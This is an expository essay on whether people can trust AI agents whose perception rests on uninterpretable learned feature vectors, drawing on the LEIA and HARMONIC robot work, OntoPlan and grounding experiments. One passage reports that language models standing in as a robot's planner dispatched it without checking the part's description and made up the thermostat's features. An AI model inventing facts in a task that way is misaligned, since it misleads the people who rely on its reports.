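# Trusting deep-learned feature vectors that are not motivated by any human-interpretable ontology

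## What an unmotivated feature vector is

A feature vector, or embedding, is the list of numbers a trained neural network uses to represent an image, an object or a word. Many AI agents rely on these vectors to perceive the world. For example, a network might convert a camera image into several hundred numbers, and everything the agent does afterwards is based on them. Usually nobody decides what each number should stand for. The network learns to compute the numbers during training, and they need not correspond to any category that people use.

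Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane (2023), in *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue*, call these lists "(unmotivated, deep-learned) feature vectors". The phrase comes from their design for language-endowed intelligent agents, which reason with hand-built concepts and use neural networks for perception. They intend these agents for critical work in which people must fully trust the conclusions. An agent may explain its reasoning in plain words, but that reasoning starts from a vector that nobody can interpret.

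### Two descriptions of a block

Suppose a robot has to stack things, and a person describes each object for it with three yes-or-no entries: "flat sides", "rolls" and "stackable". A block gets yes, no, yes, and a ball gets no, yes, no. Each entry is a motivated feature, meaning that someone chose it because it stands for something people can name. If the robot puts a ball on top of a tower, a person can check whether the ball's "stackable" entry is wrong.

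A network instead represents the same block as a list of numbers. Nirenburg and colleagues use a classifier trained on simulated attempts to place blocks, balls, cylinders and other shapes on top of a cube. It assigns each object 64 numbers. A made-up example might begin (0.31, −1.20, 0.07, ...). The classifier can tell the shapes apart, so the numbers must contain some information about how blocks and balls behave. But the numbers have no labels, and none was reserved for flatness.

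*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a property in the world, such as fur, and for whatever inside the network responds to fur. Philosophers call the property the content and the thing inside the network the vehicle. The hand-written description lists each vehicle with its content, but an unmotivated vector has only the vehicles, and someone has to find out what their contents are, if they have any.

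Hand-written descriptions become much more useful inside an ontology, an explicit, human-readable system of concepts with their properties and relations, because it allows software to draw inferences from them. Nirenburg and colleagues start from an ontology of about 160,000 statements, built on about 300 properties. Once their system has entered systemic sclerosis as a kind of autoimmune disease, the new concept inherits every property recorded for autoimmune diseases and for the broader concepts above them. The agent can then draw conclusions about systemic sclerosis that nobody typed in, and a person can retrace each one through those broader concepts.

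### How training sets the numbers

A training procedure runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from some target, and adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The choice of target strongly affects what the vectors are useful for. *How many labels do you need?* (2026), a comparison of vision models on marine species, describes the usual targets. ResNet-50 learned to classify images from 1.28 million examples that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. CLIP learned to match each image's vector to the vector of its description, using 400 million pairs of images and texts. DINOv2 learned to produce consistent vectors for altered views of the same image, using 142 million images without labels.

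The procedure without labels is the purest case. *Predicting Blastocyst Formation in IVF* (2026) describes its two parts. A "student" network computes a vector from a small crop of an image, and training pushes that vector towards the one a "teacher" network computes from a larger crop. The procedure also hides some patches of the student's image and trains the student to predict the teacher's vectors for them. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) extended this line of work to a model with seven billion parameters. The procedure scores only the whole vector and never rewards a single component for representing "flat" or "furry".

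That is also true of CLIP, although its training targets are captions in human language. The captions influence which images end up close together, but they don't assign a meaning to component 217, so a CLIP vector is still unmotivated in the sense used here. The designers do choose the length of the vector. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026), which compares models on animal photographs, lists 768 numbers for a version of CLIP, 1,280 for a version of DINOv3 and 1,536 for a version of DINOv2.

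### The rotation argument

Programs compare vectors mostly by cosine similarity. For vectors x and y it is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A common way to classify an image, which *LeVLJEPA* (2026) uses for its evaluation, is to compute a vector for each class name, compare the image's vector with all of them, and take the class with the highest cosine.

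The vectors x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees turns x into (−0.14, 0.99) and y into (0.14, 0.99), to two decimals. Every coordinate has changed, and the vectors, which used to differ on both axes, now agree exactly on the second and have opposite signs on the first. Their cosine is still 0.96 because rotation preserves the angle between them.

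The same holds in 768 dimensions. If the rest of a system uses vectors only through such products, rotating the whole space would not change the system's behavior. But a label such as "coordinate 1 is flatness" that was correct before the rotation would be wrong after it. So no single coordinate in such a space has a meaning of its own. Researchers on word vectors have long assumed this. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how stable such vectors are, treats the orientation of each training run's vectors as random and compares runs only by quantities that rotation leaves unchanged.

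The argument holds for rotations but not for every change of coordinates. Shrinking the second axis of the rotated pair to a tenth lowers the cosine from 0.96 to about −0.34. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show that this can matter in practice. In some recommender models, the prediction is a product of a user's vector and an item's vector, so stretching an axis for the items and shrinking it by the same factor for the users leaves every prediction unchanged. It does change the cosines between items, so the cosines that training produces can be arbitrary. In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the mathematics but blames the training. If training itself forces every vector to length 1, as in CLIP, the axes can no longer be stretched freely; scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not solve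 the problem. Bouhsine seems right on this point, which means a high cosine is weak evidence that two objects are alike until one knows how the model was trained.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. Rotation preserves angles, cosines, lengths and distances, while uniform rescaling preserves only angles and cosines. An arbitrary invertible linear map preserves none of these, and keeps little more than which vectors lie in a common line or plane.

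### When the axes do matter

All this assumes that nothing later in the network treats the axes differently from other directions. Many layers do treat them differently, because they apply a function to each number separately, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function leaves the original pair, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), unchanged. In the rotated pair, it changes −0.14 to 0, which raises the cosine from 0.96 to 0.99. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for its axes. One network can contain both kinds of space. In a vision transformer, according to *IRIS* (2026), one can rotate the residual stream (the running total that successive layers read and add to) without changing what the network computes, while the element-wise function inside each layer fixes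 special axes for the neurons there.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether those axes line up with anything people can name. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly excited a single unit with those that scored highest along a random direction. Both sets looked equally coherent, and they concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored each of 256 units in an image network against pixel-level labels for colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes, then counted how many distinct concepts had a matching unit. Randomly rotating the layer reduced the count by 80%, even though the layer still held exactly the same information, since a later layer could undo the rotation. The count is better evidence than the visual comparison, though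 the bar for a match was low, requiring only a 4% overlap between the unit's active region and the labelled one.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network could adapt to new axes. They rotated a layer of a trained image classifier, froze it and retrained everything after it. Accuracy did not recover, and when they did this to layer after layer, it fell about as much as if they had left those layers untrained. Even so, networks that started from different random weights did not converge on the same axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) finds that the axes of separately trained networks match more than chance would produce, but this is much weaker than full agreement. A name that fits neuron 40 in one network is therefore weak evidence of what neuron 40 represents in the next version of that network.

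### Concepts as directions

Even with privileged axes, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, the storage of more features than the vector has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If each feature is rare, two seldom occur at once, so the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses to occasional interference. In one of their small networks, five features that rarely occur together share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon, so none has an axis to itself. People train sparse autoencoders, another kind of network, to try to separate vectors into these features.

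This picture is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a feature as a direction. A vector is then a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ..., where W₁ is the direction for one feature and x₁ is the degree to which that feature is present. In the standard example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

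How far the linear representation hypothesis holds is less settled than its popularity suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Counterexamples to the strong form include language models that place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as one the claim never covered. Lee and colleagues prefer claims that name a specific model, layer, feature and test data. They also want claims to distinguish between features that can be read from a vector and features that the network uses to produce its output. This distinction matters to anyone who must rely on an agent, because a concept that can be read from a vector but plays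 no part in a decision doesn't explain that decision.

### Names and things

Ontologies also have a gap, because they define symbols through other symbols without connecting them to things in the world. An ontology might define "block" through "flat side" and "flat side" through "surface". In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and asked how symbols could get their meaning other than from the people who interpret them. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more characters. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the missing meaning of many words lies in our experience of the world. Harnad raised the problem for symbolic AI and, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts, hoped to solve it by joining symbols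 to neural networks.

A vector computed from a camera image is connected to the object in the image, but it has no place in any system of statements. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that vectors learned separately from text, images and sound fall into similar arrangements, so words may already be connected to things. That would help, but it would not establish where the ontology's concept "block" begins and ends in the shared arrangement.

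That boundary is hard to draw because of a problem known in computer vision since at least 2000, when Smeulders and colleagues named it the semantic gap. *Object Recognition as Classification via Visual Properties* (Giunchiglia and Bagchi, 2021) quotes their definition, which says that what one can extract from visual data does not coincide with what the same data mean to a user in a given situation. The relation between what people see and the words they use is many-to-many. *Aligning Visual and Lexical Semantics* (Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao, 2022) gives the example of the koto, a Japanese instrument with thirteen strings. A listener in the hall sees a stringed instrument, the concertmaster sees a koto, and the player sees the one she bought last year. Japanese has at least three words for it, and the languages of India have none. Dictionaries also record some properties that a camera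 cannot detect, such as the kind of wood. The labels on training images do not resolve the problem either. ImageNet, the standard collection, includes a guitar-shaped birthday cake labelled "acoustic guitar".

Vectors can also have dimensions that people chose for their meaning, as in philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces. Objects are still points and distance still measures dissimilarity, but each dimension is a quality such as colour, pitch or volume. Chella's *Grounding Ontologies in the External World* uses a conceptual space for robot vision. Boxes occupy one convex region of the space, meaning that any point between two boxes is also a box, and cylinders occupy another. A hammer is a pair of points, with its handle in the cylinder region and its head in the box region. Rotating a conceptual space would mix qualities such as pitch and volume, so each axis would no longer stand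 for a single quality. The space is motivated because somebody chose its axes, but it has no axis for qualities nobody thought of.

### What "unmotivated" does and does not imply

An unmotivated feature vector is, by definition, a learned vector that nobody designed around human concepts. This definition doesn't imply that the vector contains no human concepts, or that nobody can translate it into them, though people often confuse these three claims.

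The vectors in many networks do contain human concepts. The units that Bau and colleagues counted are one piece of evidence. Siméoni and colleagues also show that the main directions of variation among the vectors for an aerial photograph separate roads, houses and greenery, though no one had given the model those labels. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports that DINOv3 vectors also sort pictures from wildlife cameras into species almost perfectly. A poor score on such tests would prove less than a good one. Bau and colleagues could find only concepts on their own list, so a unit that tracked something sensible but unlisted would have scored badly.

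Whether a given vector can be translated has to be settled case by case, and the answer is usually a matter of degree. Lee and colleagues recount a case where it would have been easy to conclude too early that translation had failed. Researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello and used a linear classifier to try to read the colour of each piece from the network's vectors. The classifier was right only 62% to 75% of the time, which looked like a failure. When the researchers instead asked whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%, because the network represented the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". A vector may also represent something that people have no word for yet. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a protein-folding model that learns some important chemical structure which people do not at first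 understand.

### Reliance and warranted trust

Relying on an agent means acting on its output. Trust in the agent is warranted when evidence about the system supports that reliance. Either can occur without the other. A warehouse worker who lets a robot stack crates because there is no time to check relies on it, whether or not the evidence supports doing so. An engineer who has watched the robot pass thousands of fair trials has good evidence for relying on it, but may still inspect every crate.

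Part of the evidence for trusting the hand-written block comes from reading it, since a person can see "stackable: yes" and object before the agent acts on it. An unmotivated vector can't be read this way, so the evidence has to come from tests, either of the agent's behaviour or of a rule that assigns named concepts to its vectors. Suppose the agent calls a new object a block because its vector has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a stored one. That score supports the conclusion only if someone has tested objects like the ones the agent will meet and counted how often those that score 0.96 are blocks.

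## Tracing an agent's conclusion back to its vectors

Some of an agent's conclusions depend on unmotivated vectors and others don't, even within the same conversation. To tell them apart, one can list a conclusion's premises and trace each one to its source, which may be hand-built knowledge, something a person said, a written record or a trained network. Premises from trained networks need the most attention, because an error in one can enter the reasoning without leaving any sign.

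The language-endowed intelligent agent (LEIA) was designed to let people trace the conclusions they are meant to "fully trust".

### From image to concept

Besides its ontology, a LEIA has a lexicon and an opticon. The lexicon links about 30,000 word senses to concepts in the ontology. The opticon links images to those concepts, and Nirenburg and colleagues describe theirs as small. Each entry pairs a vector, the index, with a concept, the meaning. The system learns these pairs from labelled examples.

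When the agent receives a sentence, it writes a text meaning representation, which records what the sentence means using the ontology's concepts. *Shapes of Cognition for Computational Cognitive Modeling*, by McShane, Nirenburg and colleagues, gives the record for "Tony was watching a tiger". It contains a visual event with a human as its agent and a tiger as its theme, and it links each of them to an entry in the agent's memory. For an image, the agent writes a visual meaning representation (VMR), which also consists of concepts, so the agent can reason in the same way about what it reads and what it sees. From then on, its rules use the concepts and not the image or the vector.

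The agent also uses trained networks to process language. Machine-learned software parses each sentence before the agent interprets its meaning. When the agent speaks, its rules determine what to say and generate several candidate sentences, and a large language model selects the one that best fits the context (Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti, 2025, *Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive (C4) Modeling*). Errors in language processing are easier to spot because a person can read both the sentence and the meaning the agent recorded for it.

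### A thermostat on a ship

In 2024 the same group began to put LEIAs into robots. *HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024) describes an architecture with two layers. The strategic layer uses an ontology of 9,000 concepts to interpret what the robot perceives, choose goals and make plans. The tactical layer processes sensor data and controls the motors, relying mainly on machine learning. The layers run separately, so the robot can avoid a collision while the strategic layer is still working on a plan. Side panels on the operator's screen show the strategic layer's reasoning and its VMRs as the robot works.

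*Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026) traces one case from start to finish, run both in a simulated ship and on a physical tabletop arm. A mechanic, Daniel, tells the robot that an engine is overheating. The robot searches its ontology for causes and finds two, an obstructed pipe and a thermostat in poor repair. It reports both and gives each a value of 0.5, because nothing so far favours either. The maintenance logs then show that the thermostat is too old, and Daniel asks for a new one. The robot's plan for fetching an object requires a description of it. The robot doesn't have one, so it asks Daniel. It then searches the stores, compares what it finds with the description and brings the thermostat back.

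The robot's diagnosis depends on Daniel's report, the ontology and the logs. Vision hardly matters here, since the robot only has to take "the engine" to mean the one engine in the scene. But its conclusion that a certain object in the stores is the thermostat depends entirely on visual recognition, as does everything it then does with that object. Someone who distrusted the robot's vision could reasonably accept its diagnosis and still check the part it brought.

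### Does the learned layer need an explanation?

McShane and colleagues argued in 2025 that machine learning is good enough for the tactical layer, such as working out how to move a robotic arm, because its abilities "need no explanation". The argument is convincing for arms because anyone watching can see when one drops or misses a part. Daniel doesn't need to know why a joint turned by a certain angle, because he can see whether the thermostat arrived.

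The tactical layer also recognises objects, though, and the argument is much weaker there. In the first HARMONIC paper, Oruganti and colleagues explain that when the strategic layer sends the command "pick up a screwdriver", the tactical layer has to identify the screwdriver, find its position and orientation, and compute a path for the gripper. A bad path spoils one movement, but a wrong identification puts a false statement into the strategic layer. The strategic layer then reasons correctly from that statement, so the trace can be free of reasoning errors and still be about the wrong object.

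Daniel can check recognition by looking too, if he is there to see what the robot hands him and can tell a thermostat from similar parts. But a robot's report is most useful when he can't check it this way, either because nobody else has entered the compartment or because he sent the robot when he didn't know the parts himself.

The group's demonstrations haven't tested this. In a later paper, also titled *HARMONIC*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2025) claim that people can trace, inspect and formally verify every decision, down to individual motor commands. A footnote explains that the objects carry QR codes, which link each object to its features. The 2026 version uses similar printed markers and describes learned recognition as planned but "not central to this paper". A marker is a fully motivated feature, because somebody printed it to mean "thermostat". A person tracing the robot's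 conclusion therefore finds a printed code where a working robot would have an unmotivated vector.

### Where inspection stops

Suppose learned recognition replaces the markers. The robot photographs a part in the stores, brings it to Daniel and advises him to fit it. The part is actually a pressure switch of about the same shape as the correct part. Suppose also that the agent looks up the opticon entry whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's vector. The table traces the advice from the photograph onwards, using made-up numbers.

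| Stage | What the agent has | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A photograph of a part on a shelf | Whether it shows a thermostat |
| Vector | 768 numbers | Nothing, since the numbers have no labels |
| Opticon lookup | 0.93 for "thermostat", 0.91 for "pressure switch" | The scores, but not the reason for them |
| VMR | A thermostat, small, on the second shelf | Whether this agrees with the photograph |
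| Rule | If the object matches the request, bring it and recommend it | Whether the rule is right and applies here |
| Advice | "Fit this thermostat" | Whether it follows from the rule |

People can inspect the VMR, but they can't interpret the vector behind it. Nirenburg and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that people can inspect the output of every module in legible form. That may be true of the recognition module, because "thermostat" is a legible output, but people can't tell from that word why the network produced it.

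A record that includes the photograph is much better than one that begins with the VMR. Daniel could compare the photograph with the word "thermostat" and catch the mistake without knowing anything about vectors. He still couldn't tell which other parts the robot is likely to confuse, which he would need to know before letting it work unsupervised.

### The best reply

The designers allowed for errors in a LEIA's perception. When something doesn't fit its expectations, according to McShane and colleagues, the agent can learn on the fly, ask a human partner for help, or accept an imperfect understanding that is good enough to act on. Nirenburg and colleagues add that the agent computes its confidence partly from how vague or incomplete the sensory input is. That confidence helps determine "actionability", which is whether the agent may act on its understanding given the application's requirements.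 A robot with a blurred photograph could therefore stop and ask Daniel, and a hospital could set a stricter requirement than a warehouse.

The robots also compare objects with stored knowledge. In another 2024 paper on HARMONIC, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues have a ground vehicle and a drone search a simulated apartment for lost keys. The vehicle first asks the owner what the keys look like and where he last saw them. During the search, it compares each VMR with the set of keys stored in its memory and stops only when the features match. On the ship, the robot looks for anything resembling a thermostat and then for the right label. Checking both shape and label is useful because a part that fails one check may pass the other.

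The ontology could supply a further check. In an example from McShane and colleagues, the performer of surgery is by default a surgeon, more loosely any physician, and in an emergency any human or robot. A VMR in which a chair performs surgery would violate even the loosest of these constraints, so the agent could treat the identification as suspect.

These checks answer much of the objection, but they work best when an error makes an observation vague, incomplete or implausible. A pressure switch photographed in good light is neither vague nor incomplete, and it is plausible in a ship's stores, so the robot would have no reason to ask about it. To catch such an error, the robot's confidence would have to come from tests on real parts, which robots that read printed markers can't provide. The 0.5 values in the ship example don't help either, because they compare two causes of overheating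 and don't measure how well the robot sees.

### How errors add up

A recommendation often depends on several identifications. If it needs six, each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735,

or about 74%. Roughly one recommendation in four would then start from at least one misidentified object. To get all six right 95% of the time, each identification would have to be about 99.1% reliable.

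Real errors are seldom independent. Poor lighting, for example, might spoil all six identifications at once. The chance that all six are right can be as high as 95% if the errors always coincide, and falls to 70% if they never do. A wrong identification may also not affect the conclusion. The robot would still advise fitting a new thermostat if it had mistaken a nearby wrench for a screwdriver. Only the identifications that the conclusion needs belong in the calculation, which is another reason to trace premises first.

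The same arithmetic applies to the designers' reply. If the agent's checks catch 80% of its wrong identifications and a person then corrects them, each identification is right 99% of the time, and all six are right about 94% of the time. If the checks catch only 40%, all six are right about 83% of the time. So the benefit of asking a human depends heavily on how many of its mistakes the agent can notice.

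### Agents that skip the concepts

Many robots in 2026 have no opticon or anything like it. In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which go straight to a language model along with the vectors for the words of the instruction. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how vision-language-action models extend this by training on recorded robot movements. Some generate actions as tokens, much as a language model generates words. Others use the image and language features to guide a separate component that produces continuous movements.

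Such a robot can pick up the pressure switch without classifying it as a thermostat, so Daniel has no statement to dispute. Some models write out a subtask or an object's location in readable text before they act. But they produce that text from the same vectors, and the movement may depend on information the text leaves out.

Skipping the concepts also has an advantage, because a network that keeps the whole vector can use its details later. The opticon lookup replaces the vector's 768 numbers with one name, which loses the near tie between 0.93 and 0.91 unless the VMR records it.

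Performance doesn't yet settle the matter. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model controlling a robot from images, succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average across 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. It had no training specific to those tasks, but it beat the best specially trained robot policy they list, which succeeded in 19.34%. The HARMONIC demonstrations cover only a few chosen scenarios with marked or simulated objects, so they provide no comparable success rate.

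Oruganti and colleagues made one direct comparison in 2026, replacing the LEIA's strategic layer with six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the thermostat task. In all 30 trials where the models relied on their own knowledge, they sent the robot off before establishing what the thermostat looked like and where it was. When the models could look up the LEIA's procedures in plain English, they still did this in 60% of trials, and in 57% they made up features of the thermostat. A LEIA's fetch plan has an explicit slot for those features, so the software can detect when the slot is empty and ask.

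This is decent evidence for explicit preconditions but weaker evidence for LEIAs in general, because the researchers scored the models against the LEIA's own behaviour, in one scenario, with five trials for each model and condition. The models also received a list of objects that the tactical layer had already detected, so the experiment compared only the reasoning that follows recognition.

### Combining vectors with an ontology

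*ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model, embedding search and an ontology. Given an instruction such as "fetch a book from the living room", the language model searches for objects whose vectors are close to the wording and filters them by querying the ontology, for instance about their location. It then writes the goal in formal terms, and a conventional planning program works out the steps. Vectors help choose the objects, but the objects have names and recorded relations that a person can read.

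OntoPlan completed 89% of 150 household tasks, compared with 27% for the best competing system. Most of that reliability seems to come from the planning component, since success fell to 31% when the language model wrote the steps directly. Success was still 87% when the model was given the full scene description instead of the search tool, although the cost rose steeply in large scenes.

The failures are more informative for tracing a conclusion. OntoPlan returned 149 plans, and all of them ran without breaking a rule about when an action is possible. But the success rates imply that only 133 tasks succeeded, so 16 plans followed these rules and still did the wrong thing. Nam and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to matching a phrase in the instruction to the wrong object or place. This is the same error described above for HARMONIC, in which valid steps follow from a wrong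 identification, but OntoPlan has no camera.

Asking a person helped OntoPlan when the instruction was unclear. On ten deliberately ambiguous tasks, it reached the goal eight times when a human answered its questions, but only once when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it supports the designers' reply for cases where the agent can tell that something is missing.

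Nam and colleagues took all their scene facts from existing annotations, so the results don't show how OntoPlan would perform with a network that misidentifies objects. Its ontology could spread such mistakes. In one medium-sized scene, the reasoning software expanded 2,908 stated facts into 19,394 by applying rules such as "an object the robot carries is wherever the robot is". If one of the stated facts had come from a network and been wrong, the software would have derived further false facts from it, each with a valid justification.

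## Linking vectors to concepts with labelled examples

Before an agent can reason about a thermostat, it needs a concept link, a rule that assigns a named concept to a vector or to a direction in the vector space. The obvious way to get one is to collect labelled examples and fit a rule to them. Fitting the rule is easy, but it is much harder to show that the rule will name unlabelled objects correctly.

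### How an agent learns an opticon entry

The opticon copies the design of the lexicon. *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an entry for nodding one's head that has the same meaning as the lexicon's entry for "yes". The two entries differ only in the part that describes the form, which vision experts specify for the opticon. In the group's demonstrations up to then, people had coded the vision side by hand.

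Nirenburg and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the agent should learn its entries in five steps. Suppose the object is a valve in a ship's engine room:

1. A trained network produces vectors for several valves, each with the English label "valve".
2. The label prompts the agent to collect sentences that contain the word.
3. The agent groups these uses of the word by comparing their vectors with the vectors of the objects. This should separate valves in pipes from valves in hearts and trumpets.
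4. The sentences from the best-fitting group go to the agent's language software, which creates or updates a concept in the ontology and an entry in the lexicon.
5. The agent stores the network's vector and the concept as a new opticon entry.

None of these steps checks the original label. If someone had labelled a pressure switch "valve", the agent would learn a correct concept of a valve and attach it to the wrong object. Nirenburg and colleagues expect that people will have to validate what the agent learns, either directly or by analysing its failures. Checking the entries directly seems much safer on a ship, where a failure could flood a compartment.

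The third step is also technically awkward because the object vectors and word vectors come from different networks and have different numbers of dimensions. We can't compute the cosine between them without first converting one kind into the other.

### A bridge from words to objects

Nirenburg and colleagues demonstrated only this third step. They used a matrix M to turn a 768-number word vector from the language model BERT into a 64-number object vector. To compute M, they paired word vectors with object vectors and used ridge regression, which finds the M that minimises

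‖XM − Y‖² + λ‖M‖².

The solution is

M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

For n pairs, X is a table of n rows and 768 columns, with one word vector per row. Y has n rows and 64 columns, and each row is the object vector paired with the word vector in the same row of X. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, I is the 768 × 768 identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term measures how far the converted word vectors are from their object vectors. The second penalises large entries in M, and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A new word vector x converts to xM. Subtracting the average from each set of vectors beforehand allows for a constant shift between the two spaces, which makes the map affine.

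Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares, which *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) uses to map word vectors from one model to another. This version needs at least 768 pairs, because XᵀX has an inverse only if 768 of the word vectors are linearly independent. With fewer pairs, infinitely many matrices fit equally well, and adding the penalty makes the solution unique.

Reducing each word's vector from 768 numbers to 64 also discards information, because at least 704 independent directions in the word space have no effect on the result. This is harmless if those directions carry only grammar or style, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

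### The founding experiment

*Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2023) is the fullest test of this approach. Its data came from a simulator in which an agent tries to place one object on top of a cube. There are nine types of object: cubes, small cubes, rectangular prisms, pyramids, spheres, eggs, capsules, cylinders and cones. The dataset has 10,000 attempts, each with 43 numbers that describe the object, where the agent put it and how it moved, including its position after the simulated physics had run.

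A small network was trained on seven of the types, with 500 attempts for each. Training moved the vectors of objects of the same type closer together and those of different types further apart. The test set had 100 attempts from each of 11 classes, including cylinders and cones placed either on a flat side or on a round edge. The training data included no cylinders or cones. A search for the nearest stored vectors identified 82% of the test objects correctly, with no confusion between flat-sided and round objects.

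Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy conclude that the network had captured flatness and roundness, but a simpler explanation is that it had learned only whether an object stayed on the cube or fell off. For training, they kept flat-sided objects only if they stayed on and round ones only if they fell off, and the test cylinders and cones followed the same pattern. A network that had learned only this difference would also never mix up the two groups, and its inputs included the object's final position. The dataset also records each object's type as a number, and Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy don't say whether they removed it before training.

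To add words, they had ChatGPT write 440 short sentences about the objects and took word vectors from four language models. Word vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT have 768 numbers, and those from XLM have 2,048. They used five vectors for each target word and paired each vector with one for the object named in the same sentence. After fitting the map on object names, they used it to convert vectors for words they had left out, such as "flat" and "roll", and checked whether the five nearest objects were of the right kind. They then gave the map a "hint" by adding five pairs for each word being tested and fitting it again.

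They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a word's vectors that the method finds and the share of its assignments to that word that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The table gives each score before and after the hint.

| Word pair | Test items | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | XLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat / round | 103 | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.34 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.73 → 0.98 |
| stack / roll | 56 | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.16 → 0.89 | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.53 → 1.00 |
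| stable / unstable | 22 | 0.58 → 0.91 | 0.29 → 1.00 | 0.58 → 0.86 | 0.37 → 0.73 |
| stand / fall | 10 | 0.60 → 1.00 | 0.37 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.29 → 1.00 |
| block / ball | 30 | 0.33 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.97 |

One of BERT's figures for "stable" and "unstable" is doubtful, because the paper gives the gain as 0.63, which would make the earlier score 0.28, not 0.58.

Before the hint, at least eight of the twenty scores were below 0.5, roughly the score expected from guessing between two equally common words. RoBERTa's vectors for "flat" were closer to those for the round objects than to those for the flat ones. ALBERT, the smallest model, scored highest before the hint on four of the five pairs and improved least with it. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy suggest that ALBERT's vectors for properties already overlap with those for the objects that have them.

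They also conclude that learning object words first helps with properties and actions more than learning those first helps with objects, as psychologists have found in children. They base this mainly on how far apart the groups of converted vectors moved. The F1 scores don't support the conclusion well. Before any hint, three of the four models had higher average scores over the five word pairs in each direction when the map started from properties and actions.

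### What the experiment leaves open

Neither 2023 paper used images, although the stacking dataset contains some. The opticon is supposed to link images to concepts, so the papers did not test its central task. Nirenburg and colleagues point to other work that applies the same kind of map to visual data, and they are right that the algebra is the same. But the simulator provided every object's exact position and orientation, while camera images don't provide these directly and can contain shadows and clutter.

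The object vectors also depend partly on human categories, although nobody chose what their 64 components should mean. *Exploiting Embodied Simulation to Detect Novel Object Classes Through Interaction* (Krishnaswamy and Ghaffari, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with the same simulator, in which each object received a small push on release. The direction of the push depended on a hand-coded description of the object's symmetry. Without data on the push, the network's vectors for cylinders were nearly identical to those for cubes. Adding the data often made the network much better at recognising that an object belonged to a new class.

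Some test sets were very small. All four models scored 1.00 on "stand" and "fall" after the hint, but at 95% confidence, ten correct out of ten is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. The sentences also came from a single language model answering similar prompts, so they may be less varied than ten sentences from ten people.

XLM's score on "flat" and "round" rises from 0.73 to 0.98 after the hint, which gives the map labelled examples of those same words. This is a fair test of opticon learning, where the agent also starts from labelled examples of the concept, and it is encouraging that five examples can be enough. But only the scores before the hint show whether a link extends to concepts without labels, and they vary too much to rely on.

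### Why a close fit proves little

A map from vectors to concept labels can fit its training examples perfectly and still be worthless. For example, the word vectors for "cube" and "ball" might be (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), with the label +1 for flat and −1 for round. Multiplying the coordinates by 1, −2 and 0 and adding the results gives the correct labels, +1 for "cube" and −1 for "ball". If the labels are swapped, multiplying by −1, 2 and 0 instead fits the wrong labels just as well.

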